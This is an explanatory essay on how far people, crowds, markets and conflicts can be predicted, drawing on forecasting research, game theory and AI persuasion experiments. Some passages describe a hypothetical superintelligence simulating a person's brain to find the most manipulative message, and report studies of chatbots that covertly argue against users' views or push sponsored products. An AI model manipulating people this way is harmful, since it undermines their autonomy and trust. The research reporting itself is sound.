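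These stories are evidence only of possible causes, because people explain their lives in hindsight and another child might have lost a father without failing at school. But they do show why a longer questionnaire would not easily solve the problem. Different things had mattered in different families, so the team found no small set of extra questions that would have greatly improved the predictions.

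Adding variables can also increase the learning error. A model with 1,000 variables and an interaction between every pair has 500,500 parameters, and the teams had only 2,121 children with known grades to learn from. Records on more children would reduce the learning error but not the irreducible error.

Lundberg and colleagues did not measure how large each part is, so a perfect reasoner might have achieved a skill well above 0.2 with the same data. The irreducible part also depends on when data collection stops. Anyone predicting Bella's grades a month after her father's death could have known about it. A forecaster who can watch continuously and needs to predict only a week ahead, instead of six years, would have a much easier task.

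### More records and better models

Government registers contain many more cases than any survey. Savcisens and colleagues (2024), in *Using sequences of life-events to predict human lives*, trained a neural network on the records of Denmark's population of about six million. The network treats a life as a sequence of events, such as a diagnosis, a new job or a change of address, much as a language model treats a text as a sequence of words. It predicted which adults who were not yet old would die within the next four years, and was right about 78% of the time on a test group in which half of the people had died.

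In real life, far fewer than half die. Suppose that 1% of a group will die within four years, and that the network correctly classifies 78% of those who die and 78% of those who survive. It would then predict death for about 23% of the group, and only 3.5% of those people would die. An insurer could profit from knowing that someone's risk is 3.5% instead of 1%, but that wouldn't tell the insurer whether the person will die.

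Language models have made it possible to make predictions about people from what they write and say. *Large language models predict cognition and education*, a 2025 study, used short essays that British children born in 1958 had written at age 11. The essays predicted the children's cognitive abilities and later education about as well as, or better than, genetic data or expert assessments. These traits are stable and show in almost everything a person writes, so they are much easier to predict than an eviction.

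Predicting particular answers is harder. *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (Park et al., 2024) gave a language model the transcript of a two-hour interview with each participant, then asked the model to answer survey questions as that person would. The model matched about 69% of the participants' answers. When the participants retook the survey two weeks later, they matched about 81% of their earlier answers.

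A predictor could score higher than that 81%. Suppose someone answers yes to a question 90% of the time, depending on mood. Two of this person's answers will agree 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²), but always predicting yes will be right 90% of the time. The language model was therefore further from the highest possible score than the comparison suggests.

Peng and colleagues (2025) tested similar "digital twins" in 19 new studies, many on subjects the background data did not cover directly. The correlation between the twins' answers and the real people's averaged only about 0.2, which corresponds to a skill of at most 0.04. Detailed personal data helped the twins rank people but did little to help them predict people's exact answers.

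Forecasts are more accurate when they cover only the next step. Binz and colleagues (2025) trained a language model called Centaur on more than 10 million choices that 60,000 people made in psychology experiments. Centaur predicted the choices of new participants better than specialised psychological models did in almost every experiment. Before each prediction, it received the participant's earlier choices in the same task, so its data about the person were always up to date.

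### Persuasion as a test

Predictions of how a person will respond can be used to influence them. AI Impacts describes how a superintelligence might simulate a person's brain, try out many messages on the simulation, and send the real person the one that worked best. It thinks this would fail if brains are impossible to simulate, and that the limit on how much people can be manipulated is plausibly fairly low.

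Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, tested a crude version of this method without any brain simulation. In their experiments, 76,977 British adults each discussed a political issue with one of 19 language models, which tried to persuade them. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, and the average version of the AI moved them by 9.4 points. In some conversations, a second model compared at least 12 possible replies at every turn and chose the one that it predicted would persuade best. The team also varied the size of the models, their instructions and what they knew about the participant:

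| Change | Extra persuasion, in points |
|---|---|
| Ten times more computing in training | 1.6 |
| A hundred times more computing in training | 3.2 |
| Choosing the best of 12 or more replies, open models | 2.3 |
| Choosing the best of 12 or more replies, leading commercial models | 0.6 |
| Telling the model to rely on facts and evidence | 2.3 |
| Personalisation | 0.4 |
| A newer version of GPT-4o instead of an older one | 3.5 |

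Larger models were more persuasive, but each tenfold increase in computing added the same small amount, much as each tenfold improvement in measuring a chaotic system extends the forecast by a fixed time. At that rate, ten more points would take about two million times as much computing. The relationship is also unreliable for the commercial models, whose persuasiveness depended more on how their developers had trained them after the main training run.

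Personalisation helped least. The models knew the participant's initial opinion and reasons, and in some versions also nine facts such as age and party. A close friend knows much more, so the result doesn't show that deep knowledge of a person would be useless. A smaller experiment, reported in *Personalized to Persuade* (Yazan, 2026), also found strong effects without tailoring. An AI assistant argued against an expert's recommendation in a fictional scenario, and the 407 participants were more likely to side with the assistant than with the expert, even when the assistant used no information about their interests or background.

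### Why AI persuades better than people

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research, and competed for cash prizes. They moved opinions by 8.3 points, and the AI moved opinions by 4.6 points more than they did. Some of the debaters then practised against the AI and studied what it would have said in their place, but this didn't significantly improve their results.

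The AI's advantage disappeared when the team made it write as briefly and slowly as the debaters. Without those limits, it wrote 294 words per reply to their 54, and made about 37 checkable claims per conversation instead of 12. It seems to have won mainly by supplying more arguments, since a better understanding of each listener should still have helped when its replies were shorter. Once the team allowed for chance, skill varied by only about 0.7 points within each group of humans. If reading people well gave a large advantage in these conversations, some of the debaters should have stood out.

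Instructing a chatbot to rely on information can make it more or less persuasive, depending on the model. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, measured how many more people took the chatbot's side after a conversation. For GPT-5, the increase was 20 in every 100 people when it chose its own approach, but only 11 when it was instructed to rely on information. The same instructions slightly helped Claude Sonnet 4.5, the most persuasive model overall. The researchers also found that chatbots changed more minds than campaign advertisements did.

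AI can also change what people do. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), a conversation with an AI made participants 12.8 percentage points more likely to sign a real petition. The versions of the AI that changed opinions most did not change behaviour most, so a good prediction of someone's opinions may be a poor guide to their behaviour. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), participants chose one of five books. Between 22% and 61% chose the sponsored one, depending on the version of the experiment, compared with the 20% expected from random choice. Hackenburg and colleagues let participants give away part of a £1 bonus, and the AI raised the average donation by 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for professional fundraisers.

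### How much of the effect survives

Much of the change in opinion fades. In the 2025 experiments, about 40% of the effect of a conversation with GPT-4o remained after a month. When the 2026 team contacted its participants again, typically ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero.

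Persuasion is also much harder when people are free to talk about something else. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built a general-purpose chatbot and let 3,160 American voters use it for four weeks. For the next eight weeks, some participants' chatbots quietly argued against their views on a universal basic income whenever it fit the conversation. This changed support for a payment of $1,500 a month by about 1 percentage point, compared with 21 points for a single open attempt to persuade other participants.

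The chatbot found an opening to raise the subject in only 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the participants never saw it mentioned. But this does not fully explain the weak effect, because participants whose usual topics offered more openings had over twice as many persuasive conversations as those whose topics offered few, and were no more persuaded. A passing remark probably persuades much less than a sustained argument. Participants also rated the persuasive chatbot as more biased and were less willing to keep using it. Velez and colleagues had deliberately kept its instructions restrained. A blunter chatbot might persuade more people, but more people would also notice that it was trying to persuade them.

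### Whether persuasion has a ceiling

Hackenburg and colleagues estimated from their 2025 data that the best combination of model, training and instructions would move opinions by 15.9 points on average, and by 26.5 among people who initially disagreed. These figures reflect the best methods the team tried, not an upper limit. The models are now well over a year old, and each conversation was a short, polite exchange between strangers. Nobody has run a controlled experiment in which an AI spends a year befriending someone, reads their private messages, or offers them a bribe.

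The results count against the idea that a clever enough message can make almost anyone agree. In the 2026 experiments, 48% of the people who began by opposing a position supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24 to 34% after talking to the humans. About half of the opponents who talked to the AI didn't change sides, even though changing a survey answer required no sacrifice. Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI will not be much better than trained people at persuading anyone to act against their own interests, but these experiments did not test that.

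A persuader who can approach many people doesn't need to predict accurately how any of them will respond. If 30 people each have an independent 10% chance of agreeing to a request, the chance that at least one will agree is 96%, even if nobody can tell in advance who will. However, a persuader who asks all 30 should expect about 27 refusals, and anyone who refuses might report the request.

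## Predicting groups, markets and societies

Someone who asks 30 people for a favour can be fairly sure that at least one will agree, but may not know which one. Totals are often easier to predict than individual choices because individual surprises tend to cancel out. They cancel out only while people decide separately. When people copy one another, a few chance decisions early on can spread through the whole group, and adding more people no longer makes the total easier to predict.

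### When crowds average out and when they don't

Suppose each of 10,000 commuters has a 30% chance of driving to work on a given day, and each decides independently. Nobody can say with confidence whether a particular commuter will drive, but the total is easy to predict. The average is 3,000 drivers, with a standard deviation of √(10,000 × 0.3 × 0.7), or about 46. On 95% of days the total will fall between about 2,910 and 3,090, within 3% of the average. With a million commuters, it would fall within 0.3%.

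Suppose two new songs, A and B, start with one download each. Every listener downloads one of them, and the chance of choosing A equals A's share of the downloads so far.

1. The first listener chooses A or B with equal probability.
2. If the first listener chose A, it now has two of the three downloads, so the second listener chooses A with a probability of 2/3.
3. The chance that both choose A is therefore 1/2 × 2/3, or 1/3. The chance that both choose B is also 1/3, which leaves 1/3 for one download each.

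However many people join, every possible split between the songs is equally likely. After 10,000 listeners, or a million, A is as likely to have about 5% of the downloads as about 50%. If 10,000 listeners had ignored one another and chosen at random, A's share would have ended up between 49% and 51% about 95% of the time.

Because the two songs don't differ, studying them can't help predict how downloads will eventually split between them, but watching the first few listeners can. If A has 70 of the first 100 downloads, its eventual share will probably be within 9 percentage points of 70%.

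### The same songs in eight worlds

*Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (Salganik, Dodds and Watts, 2006) tested how far real people behave like this. The researchers built a website, Music Lab, where 14,341 visitors, mostly teenagers and young adults, could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands and download the ones they liked. A fifth of the visitors saw only the names of the bands and songs. The researchers randomly assigned the rest to eight separate "worlds" of about 700 people each, where they could also see how often earlier visitors to the same world had downloaded each song.

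Every world started with the same songs, no downloads and a similar mix of people. The team ran the experiment twice. The first time, each visitor saw the songs in random order. The second time, visitors to the eight worlds saw the most popular songs at the top, which made other people's choices harder to ignore.

The team measured a song's quality by its share of downloads among visitors who saw no download counts. In all eight worlds, the most popular songs had a larger share of downloads, and the least popular a smaller share, than in that group. A song's share also varied more between worlds than between random halves of that group. The comparison with random halves was needed because each world recorded only about 20 downloads per song, so shares would have differed somewhat between worlds even if nobody had copied anyone. Both the inequality between songs and the variation between worlds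 were greater in the second experiment.

The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible. The song "Lockdown" ranked 26th in quality but came first in one world and 40th in another, according to Duncan Watts's magazine article *Is Justin Timberlake a Product of Cumulative Advantage?*. A song in the top five for quality had a 50% chance of finishing in the top five for downloads, compared with about 10% if quality had made no difference. Even someone who could judge quality perfectly would therefore be wrong half the time when picking hits.

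In real markets, advertising and reviews probably make people influence one another more than they did on the website. *Leading the Herd Astray*, a follow-up with 12,207 participants, showed visitors false download counts that reversed the songs' true order of popularity. Over time, the false popularity became real for most songs, though the reversal did not hold for the market as a whole. Whoever controls such popularity figures can therefore influence results that nobody could have predicted from the songs.

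According to Salganik and colleagues, no amount of extra knowledge about the songs or the participants could remove this unpredictability. Their evidence is unusually strong because they ran the same history eight times with real people, much as meteorologists run their models repeatedly. But it applies to a predictor who knows the songs and the general population. One who also knew the order in which 700 particular people would arrive, and how each would react to the counts, might do much better. Nobody could have collected that information, so the error was irreducible in practice.

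### How much of a cascade anyone could foresee

Social media companies record copying in great detail. When someone posts a link and others repost it, the chain of reposts is called a *cascade*. In *Exploring limits to prediction in complex social systems*, Martin, Hofman and colleagues (2016) used 852 million Twitter posts from February 2015 to try to predict the size of cascades before the cascades started. They trained their models on the first three weeks and tested them on the last week. They used the average size of all cascades as the baseline.

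Information about the link, including how well it had done before, gave a skill below 0.05. Basic facts about the person posting it, such as the number of followers, gave almost 0.2. Adding how often others had reposted that person's earlier posts raised the skill to 0.42, or 0.48 among posts with complete data. No other information improved it noticeably. A skill of 0.48 means the typical error was only 28% smaller than the baseline's.

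The team then estimated how much perfect knowledge could add. They simulated 8 billion cascades on an artificial network of 7 million users, in which each user who received a link passed it on to each contact with a fixed probability. By starting the same link from the same user 1,000 times, they could measure how much the result varied when a predictor knew everything about the start:

- If all links were equally infectious, perfect knowledge gave a skill of 0.93.
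- If infectiousness varied by 15% from link to link, perfect knowledge gave a skill of only 0.60, probably because the more infectious links produced larger cascades whose sizes varied more.
- If the predictor had to estimate the infectiousness, raising the error in that estimate from 20% to 30% reduced the skill from 0.8 to below 0.6, even when all links were equally infectious.

Martin and colleagues conclude that the realistic limit on accuracy is not far above what their best model achieved. This is weaker evidence than the Music Lab experiment, because the simulation assumes that chance decides each repost. Real people repost for reasons, some of which might be observable. The models also relied mainly on links' source, topic and past success, and a modern language model that read the articles might predict better. On the other hand, the user's past success alone predicted almost as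 well as all the other information combined, which suggests the data held little more of use. Cascades have been mostly unpredictable so far, but the study doesn't prove that they are inherently unpredictable.

As with the two songs, prediction becomes easier once the process has begun. *Can Cascades be Predicted?* (2014) therefore examines whether a cascade that has already reached a certain size will double. Martin and colleagues excluded this kind of forecast because it can help an advertiser choose which post to promote but not write a successful one.

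### Forecast horizons in three fields

Researchers cannot rerun a real epidemic, economy or war, so they can only compare forecasts with the one outcome that happened and check whether those forecasts were more accurate than those from a simple rule.

| What people forecast | Simple baseline | How far ahead forecasts beat it |
|---|---|---|
| Reported COVID-19 cases | Latest weekly number | One to two weeks, and less reliably when cases change fast |
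| COVID-19 deaths | Latest weekly number | About four weeks |
| Quarterly economic growth | Historical average | About two quarters |
| Where conflict deaths occur | No change | Up to three years |
| Changes in the number of conflict deaths | No change | Barely, even a few months ahead |

Lopez, Cramer and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020–2021*, checked 9.7 million forecasts of cases one to four weeks ahead. Only 7 of 22 teams beat the baseline for individual states, and 11 teams beat it for the whole country. A combined forecast did better than most of its members, but it also failed when it was most needed: as three of the waves grew, fewer than half of the actual case counts fell within ranges that should have contained 95% of them.

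In September 2021, the organisers of the US COVID-19 Forecast Hub cut their main combined forecast of cases from four weeks ahead to one, according to *The United States COVID-19 Forecast Hub dataset*. Three months later, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention stopped publishing COVID-19 case forecasts. *National and subnational short-term forecasting of COVID-19 in Germany and Poland* reports that combined case forecasts in both countries did no better than the baseline three and four weeks ahead.

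Small errors matter because infections multiply. If each infected person infects 1.3 others instead of 1.1, and each round of infection takes five days, new infections will be 2.7 times as numerous after a month. People also change how often they meet others during an outbreak, and few of the American models included forecasts of these changes.

Forecasts of deaths did better than forecasts of cases because people usually die some weeks after testing positive, so reported cases gave early warning of deaths. Cases had no equally good early signal. Other data have helped less. *Assessing the Utility of Over‐The‐Counter Medication to Track Influenza Season Timing* found that adding medicine sales did not consistently improve influenza forecasts in South Africa, and that the best forecast one week ahead simply repeated the latest value.

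Combining more models also brings diminishing returns. In the winter of 2024–25, the 90% ranges given by England's respiratory forecasters often contained close to 90% of the results, but the forecasts reached only 14 days ahead, according to *Evaluation of short-term multi-target respiratory forecasts over winter 2024-25 in England*. These forecasters stated their uncertainty more accurately than the American teams had, but this doesn't show that forecasters can now predict further ahead.

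**Economic growth.** The Bundesbank's *The trouble with predictions* (2018) examined professional economists' average forecasts for the G7 economies from 1995 to 2016, and for the euro area from 2002. Forecasts of quarterly growth were no better than the historical average when they looked more than about two quarters ahead. Inflation forecasts seemed to beat the average up to three quarters ahead, but only because they covered changes over a whole year, part of which had already happened.

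The same effect explains why annual growth appears more predictable. Lahiri (2006) found that forecasts of annual growth had little value more than 18 months ahead. Economists measure that time to the end of the year being forecast, so 18 months ahead is only six months before the year begins. Two years ahead, forecasts beat a guess of no change in only seven countries.

The Bundesbank notes that other methods often fail to improve on the average of economists' forecasts, so better models have not clearly extended how far ahead forecasts are useful. It also warns that its sample may be too small to detect slight forecasting skill at longer horizons. The data end in 2016, so they don't measure what recent AI models could add.

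**Armed conflict.** VIEWS, an early-warning system developed by researchers in Uppsala and Oslo, forecasts deaths in conflicts month by month. War and peace both tend to persist, so a forecast of no change is hard to beat. In 2020 the VIEWS team invited other researchers to predict how the number of deaths would change over the following months. *The 2023/24 VIEWS Prediction Challenge* (Hegre, Vesco and colleagues, 2024) reports that most of the models did worse than the no-change forecast on common measures. But some models beat it, and *The Results of a Prediction Competition Suggest the Fog of War* (Vesco, Colaresi and Hegre, 2022) concludes that useful signals exist months ahead, though there is probably a limit to how accurate the forecasts can be.

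Forecasters do much better at predicting where violence will occur. In *Next-Generation Conflict Forecasting*, von der Maase (2025) trained a neural network only on past deaths in map squares about 55 km wide. He tested it on three years of data from Africa and scored it by average precision, which is high when violence occurs in the squares a model ranks as most dangerous. For conflicts involving a state, a random ranking would score about 0.005, a no-change forecast scored 0.13, the 2020 version of VIEWS scored 0.27, and the new network scored 0.30. The network's score fell from about 0.6 at the start of the three years to below 0.25 by the end.

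VIEWS also used data on protests, geography, the economy and political institutions, so more kinds of data did not guarantee a better ranking. Von der Maase explains that many of these data change too slowly, or are measured too rarely, to predict violence in a particular month. However, while the network was good at ranking places by danger, it estimated the probability of violence poorly, with a Brier score of 0.009, worse than 0.005 for VIEWS and 0.007 for the no-change forecast.

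Forecasts continue to improve with newer models. *The geometry of conflict* (2026) reports a method that beats VIEWS over six months, although the VIEWS team had tuned its system for forecasts over 36 months. It remains extremely hard to predict a war starting in a peaceful country, which is the most useful forecast. *The Hard Problem of Prediction for Conflict Prevention* describes a model that achieved some skill at this by using the topics of 3.8 million newspaper articles.

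The forecast horizons in all three fields are practical limits. Meteorologists can estimate an intrinsic limit from paired model runs, but no model of an economy or a war is realistic enough for such a test to reveal much about the real world. The evidence therefore doesn't rule out large improvements, but nobody has shown that they are possible.

### When a few events make up most of the total

A distribution has a *heavy tail* if rare, very large events make up much of the total. If the number of wars with more than x deaths were proportional to x^(−1.2), the largest 1% of wars would account for 46% of all deaths. By contrast, the tallest 1% of adults account for little more than 1% of adults' combined height.

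When outcomes are heavy-tailed, a forecaster can be right nearly every time and still miss almost everything important. In the data that Hegre and colleagues use, 87% of monthly death totals for individual countries are zero, so a forecaster who always predicted no deaths would miss every war and still be right 87% of the time.

*Dynamic Attention (DynAttn)* (2025) reports that conflicts killed people in 77 countries in the year to July 2025. The 57,166 deaths in Ukraine were more than three times the number in any other country. For 2026, the Peace Research Institute Oslo published VIEWS forecasts of 28,300 battle deaths in Ukraine and 23,300 in the nine places with the next-highest forecasts combined. Whether there is a ceasefire in Ukraine could therefore affect the world total more than all the forecast errors for those nine places.

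Forecasting only an average can hide a small chance of disaster. In an example adapted from Hegre and colleagues, one district has a 60% chance of two deaths next month and another has a 1% chance of 120. The average is 1.2 deaths in both, but only the second district risks a massacre. The 2023/24 VIEWS challenge therefore asked teams for a range of possible outcomes with their probabilities.

This makes it possible to warn of a disaster without claiming to know when it will happen. In *Forests of Uncertaint(r)ees* (2025), for example, sudden spikes of violence appear as unlikely outcomes within the predicted range. But rare events provide few chances to test a forecast. If a forecaster gives each of 100 separate disasters a 1% chance and none happens, the true chance could easily have been 1% or close to zero. Better reasoning might improve such estimates for years before anyone could prove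 it from the results.

### What stays predictable for years

Population changes slowly because most of the people who will be alive in ten years are already alive. In a country of 10 million people with 100,000 births a year, overestimating births by 10% every year for a decade would make the population forecast only 100,000 people, or 1%, too high. War or mass migration can cause much larger errors, but in most countries total population is far easier to predict than next year's economic growth.

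Variables that change slowly also help to predict less stable outcomes, such as armed conflict. *Predicting Armed Conflict, 2010–2050* describes a model that combined each country's history of conflict with long-range projections, including United Nations population projections. In a test on past data, the model correctly identified 79% of conflicts seven to nine years ahead, with false alarms in 8.5% of peaceful cases.

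The researchers published their real forecasts in 2011. Nygård, Hegre and Landsverk (2021), in *Can We Predict Civil War?*, compared them with what had happened by 2018. If any probability of at least 30% counted as a prediction of war, the model had predicted nearly 70% of wars, with a false-alarm rate of 3.5%. At a threshold of 50%, it had predicted only 30% of them. It missed the wars that began in Libya and Syria in 2011, after political upheavals that it did not take into account. It could usually predict which countries would have wars, but not when the wars would start. Much of its success came from countries with a history of conflict, so its record is less impressive than the 70% figure might suggest.

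Many institutional routines are predictable because people work to keep them regular. Governments pass budgets every year, schools open each autumn, and laws fix the dates of elections, which makes the dates much easier to predict than the results. If something disrupts the schedule, officials usually try to restore it. The United States held its 1864 presidential election on time despite the Civil War.

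Predictability of this kind gives little advantage over rivals, because anyone can look up a population projection or an election date. A better forecaster could gain more by combining slowly changing variables into more accurate estimates of risk. An aid agency could use such estimates to decide where to store food, even if it had no idea when a war would start. The estimates would be much less useful to someone whose plan required a government to fall in a particular month.

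## When the people being predicted can respond

In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern used a Sherlock Holmes story to show that people can anticipate a prediction and change what they do, a difficulty weather forecasters never face. Holmes is fleeing London on the train to Dover, where he can take a boat to the Continent. As the train leaves, he sees his enemy Professor Moriarty on the platform and guesses that Moriarty will hire a faster train and wait at Dover. Holmes therefore gets off at Canterbury, and Moriarty's train passes him. Morgenstern asked what would have happened if Moriarty had been cleverer. He would have foreseen the stop and gone to Canterbury, but Holmes, foreseeing that, would have stayed on to Dover. Each further step of reasoning reverses the answer, so two perfect reasoners would never settle on one.

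Morgenstern and the mathematician John von Neumann solved the problem in 1944 by letting both men choose at random. They gave Moriarty 100 points for catching Holmes, −50 if Holmes escaped from Dover, and 0 if Holmes got off at Canterbury while Moriarty went on to Dover. Holmes's best strategy is to get off at Canterbury 60% of the time. Moriarty then averages 40 points whether he goes to Dover (0.4 × 100) or stops at Canterbury (0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 50), so he gains nothing by thinking harder, even if he knows Holmes's probabilities. Moriarty's own best strategy is to go to Dover 60% of the time, and he catches Holmes 48% of the time.

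### Matching pennies

In the game of matching pennies, two players each secretly turn a coin to heads or tails. One of them, the predictor, wins if the coins match, and the opponent wins if they differ. If the predictor picks heads with probability p and the opponent picks heads with probability q, the predictor wins with probability

W = pq + (1 − p)(1 − q).

When q is 1/2, W is p/2 + (1 − p)/2, which equals 1/2 for every value of p. Computation can change only p, so a predictor that uses a year of the world's electricity on each round has the same W as one that always picks heads.

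This result requires a random source that the predictor cannot observe or reconstruct. Many computer programs produce "random" numbers from a fixed formula and a secret starting number, which a predictor with enough computing power could find by trying every possible value. A 64-bit starting number has about 2 × 10¹⁹ possible values, few enough for a large computer to try them all. A 256-bit one has about 10⁷⁷, far more than the 10³² operations considered feasible here. This kind of search does not work against a device that generates random numbers by measuring quantum noise, because it has no starting number.

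If the opponent picks heads 60% of the time, W becomes 0.4 + 0.2p, so a predictor who always picks heads wins 60% of rounds. At a dollar a round, the average profit is $20 per hundred rounds. The predictor needs about a hundred rounds to notice the bias, because the share of heads in a hundred fair tosses typically differs from 50% by 5 percentage points. After that, a superintelligence would win no more often than a schoolchild unless the opponent's choices contained subtler patterns, such as a habit of switching after a loss.

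Randomising protects a player from being outguessed but can keep that player from exploiting a foolish opponent. Tian, Li and colleagues (2019) note in *Beating humans in a penny-matching game by leveraging cognitive hierarchy theory* that the game ends in a draw on average if either player randomises evenly. Randomising also doesn't make an unequal game fair. Moriarty still averages 40 points because his options are better than Holmes's.

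### How random people are

In the early 1950s, Claude Shannon and David Hagelbarger of Bell Labs built machines that played matching pennies by looking for patterns in how their human opponents responded to wins and losses. Hagelbarger's machine won 5,218 of 9,795 rounds, or 53%. Luck alone would produce a margin that large less than once in a billion runs of that length. A program by Tian and colleagues also estimates how many steps ahead a player is reasoning, and it beat 27 of 30 volunteers.

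A physics experiment produced a far larger record of people trying to be unpredictable. Abellán, Acín and colleagues needed unpredictable settings for tests of quantum mechanics, so they asked about 100,000 people to type zeros and ones in a video game (*Challenging local realism with human choices*, 2018). A program tried to guess each digit, and players scored when it was wrong. Of the 97 million digits, 52.4% were zeros. About 64% differed from the digit before, so someone who always guessed a change would have been right that often.

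People can act more randomly when they get feedback. In *Characterizing human random-sequence generation in competitive and non-competitive environments* (Wong, Merholz and Maoz, 2021), students played 200 rounds of rock-paper-scissors against a program that exploited their patterns. The researchers then tried to compress each student's moves, which works only if a sequence contains repeated patterns. By this test, the moves were as random as computer-generated ones. The improvement disappeared once the game ended, and students told to be random did no better than the rest. A compression test on so few moves could miss patterns that a specialised program would find.

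People's patterns differ, which limits how much a predictor can learn from a crowd. *The Theory is Predictive, but is it Complete?* (2017) uses a large set of real rock-paper-scissors games to count how often each throw followed every possible run of four throws. Predictions based on these counts had only about half a percent less error than blind guesses. In *Multi-AI competing and winning against humans in iterated Rock-Paper-Scissors game* (2020), simple programs that learned from a player's own moves beat most people, but the program that worked best varied greatly from player to player.

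People are also poor at finding patterns in other people's behavior. *Understanding Human Limits in Pattern Recognition* (2025) models an experiment in which players failed to adapt to opponents who followed complex sequences. A machine could therefore outplay people both by predicting them and by being harder to predict.

People can remove the first advantage by tossing a coin only if they realise that someone is trying to predict them and both options are acceptable to them. A general who tosses a coin to choose between a good road and a swamp crosses the swamp half the time. If crossing it is worse than being caught on the road, the general does better to take the road every time, and the enemy can predict that.

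### Forecasts that change what they forecast

Morgenstern thought that any economic forecast with enough authority would change people's behaviour and so make itself wrong. *Performative Prediction: Past and Future* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) gives the example of a traffic service that predicts a quiet road, which drivers then fill. The service could allow for this reaction, but drivers would react to the adjusted forecast too, and so on without end.

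Grunberg and Modigliani (1954), in *The Predictability of Social Events*, showed that a forecaster can escape this regress. Suppose that when a service forecasts that a fraction f of drivers will use a bridge, a fraction 0.8 − 0.6f actually does:

f = 0.8 − 0.6f, so f = 0.5.

A public forecast that 50% of drivers will take the bridge comes true, whereas a forecast of 80% would bring only 32%. Such a self-confirming forecast always exists if the outcome has fixed upper and lower limits and changes continuously with the forecast. On a square graph of outcome against forecast, an unbroken line from the left edge to the right edge must meet the diagonal, where the two are equal. Herbert Simon made the same argument about election forecasts in the same year.

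The theorem proves that such a forecast exists, but finding it still requires knowing how people will react. Reactions can also change abruptly. For example, if a school gives extra help to every student whose forecast chance of graduating is below 50%, a tiny change in the forecast can greatly change the outcome. *Epistemic Limits of Empirical Finance* (2023) notes that some critics think continuous reactions are rare in society. Jordan found in *On the predictability of economic events* (1980) that even in an otherwise well-behaved economy, a correct public forecast may not exist unless it uses only a very narrow class of data.

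Forecasters who don't know how people will react can publish a forecast, observe the result, retrain their model and try again. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gives conditions under which this process settles. In the bridge example, a first forecast of 80% leads to forecasts of 32%, 61%, 44% and 54%, and each error is 60% as large as the one before. If drivers reacted twice as strongly, so that the outcome was 1.1 − 1.2f, a forecast of 50% would still come true. But each round of retraining would multiply the error by 1.2 and move the forecast further from 50%.

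The general condition for retraining to settle is

ε < γ/β.

Here ε is how far the data can shift when the model changes by one unit. The *loss* is the model's measure of error, and γ is its minimum curvature, a measure of how sharply error rises around the best model. β limits how fast the slope of the loss can change when the data or the model changes. If the condition holds, each retraining reduces the distance from the stable model to at most εβ/γ times its previous value. For the bridge, with squared error, β equals γ, so the condition is that ε is below 1. If the condition fails, retraining may never settle. In one of the team's examples, the event happens only when the forecast is below 50%, so the retrained forecast keeps alternating between 100% and 0%.

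Randomising helps here too. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proved that a forecaster who can choose between forecasts at random can always efficiently find ones that match outcomes on average, even when a small change in the forecast causes a sudden change in how people react. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) extends this to retraining. If the forecaster keeps retraining and then picks one of the past models at random, the mixture becomes stable however people react.

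A forecaster can be right on average and still be almost useless. Perdomo imagines an event whose probability is one percentage point above any forecast of up to 50%, and one point below any higher forecast. A forecaster who chooses at random between 50% and very slightly more will be right on average, but will have a Brier score of about 0.25, the worst possible in this example. A forecaster who always forecasts 0% makes the event happen only 1% of the time and scores 0.01. The second forecaster does better by changing the outcome, which Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call "steering" to distinguish it from learning.

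### Why markets erase the patterns that traders find

A private forecast doesn't change the outcome until someone acts on it. In a market, that means trading, which moves the price. Suppose a trader discovers that a share selling for $100 on Monday will reach $102 by Friday. The trader starts buying, and each purchase raises the price a little. By the time it reaches $102, the trader has paid an average of about $101 a share, and the predictable rise is gone. If rivals make the same forecast, they buy earlier and leave less profit for everyone.

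Some patterns survive because they are too small to cover the cost of trading or too risky to bet on heavily. The economists Sanford Grossman and Joseph Stiglitz argued in 1980 that prices can't reflect all available information, because then nobody could earn back the cost of gathering it. *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?* (McLean and Pontiff, 2016) studied 97 patterns that researchers had reported in American share returns. Average profits were 26% lower in the years after the original data ended, and 58% lower after publication. The first drop suggests that some of the patterns were partly flukes, and much of the further drop probably came from investors trading on the published research.

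A better forecaster earns the most from a new pattern at first, before competition reduces the profit. If a pattern earns $10 million in its first year and rivals halve the profit every year, it will never earn more than $20 million in total. To keep earning, the forecaster has to keep finding new patterns before rivals do. An AI far ahead of other traders could make a great deal of money this way, but its advantage would shrink as others copied its trades or acquired similar systems.

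Prices can be unpredictable even when the events that move them are predictable. If satellite images show that a wheat harvest will fail, everyone can forecast the shortage, but the price of wheat rises as soon as traders see the images. Competition among traders removes the profit from shared information without making the harvest any harder to predict.

### A world of many AI agents

As AI agents take over more decisions, forecasters will increasingly have to predict machines. Some are currently easier to predict than people. Yang and Zhang (2025), in *Failure to Mix*, asked language models to answer "1" with 49% probability and "0" otherwise. The models answered "0" nearly every time. *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity* (2025) suggests that the training that turns a raw language model into an assistant is part of the cause, since it made models more predictable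 at rock-paper-scissors.

*Do Language Models Mix?* (Foster, 2026) tested six newer models on a version of matching pennies in which matching on one of the two actions pays a larger prize. In theory, the player trying to match should still choose each action half the time, because an opponent can exploit any preference for the larger prize. When that prize was eight times the base amount, all six models chose the action with the larger prize at least 95% of the time if they reasoned first, as 96% of human players had in an earlier experiment. With a base prize of $100, an opponent who knew this could earn at least $195 a game on average, instead of $150 against a player who chose each action half the time. When the two matching prizes were equal, the models almost always chose whichever action the instructions listed first.

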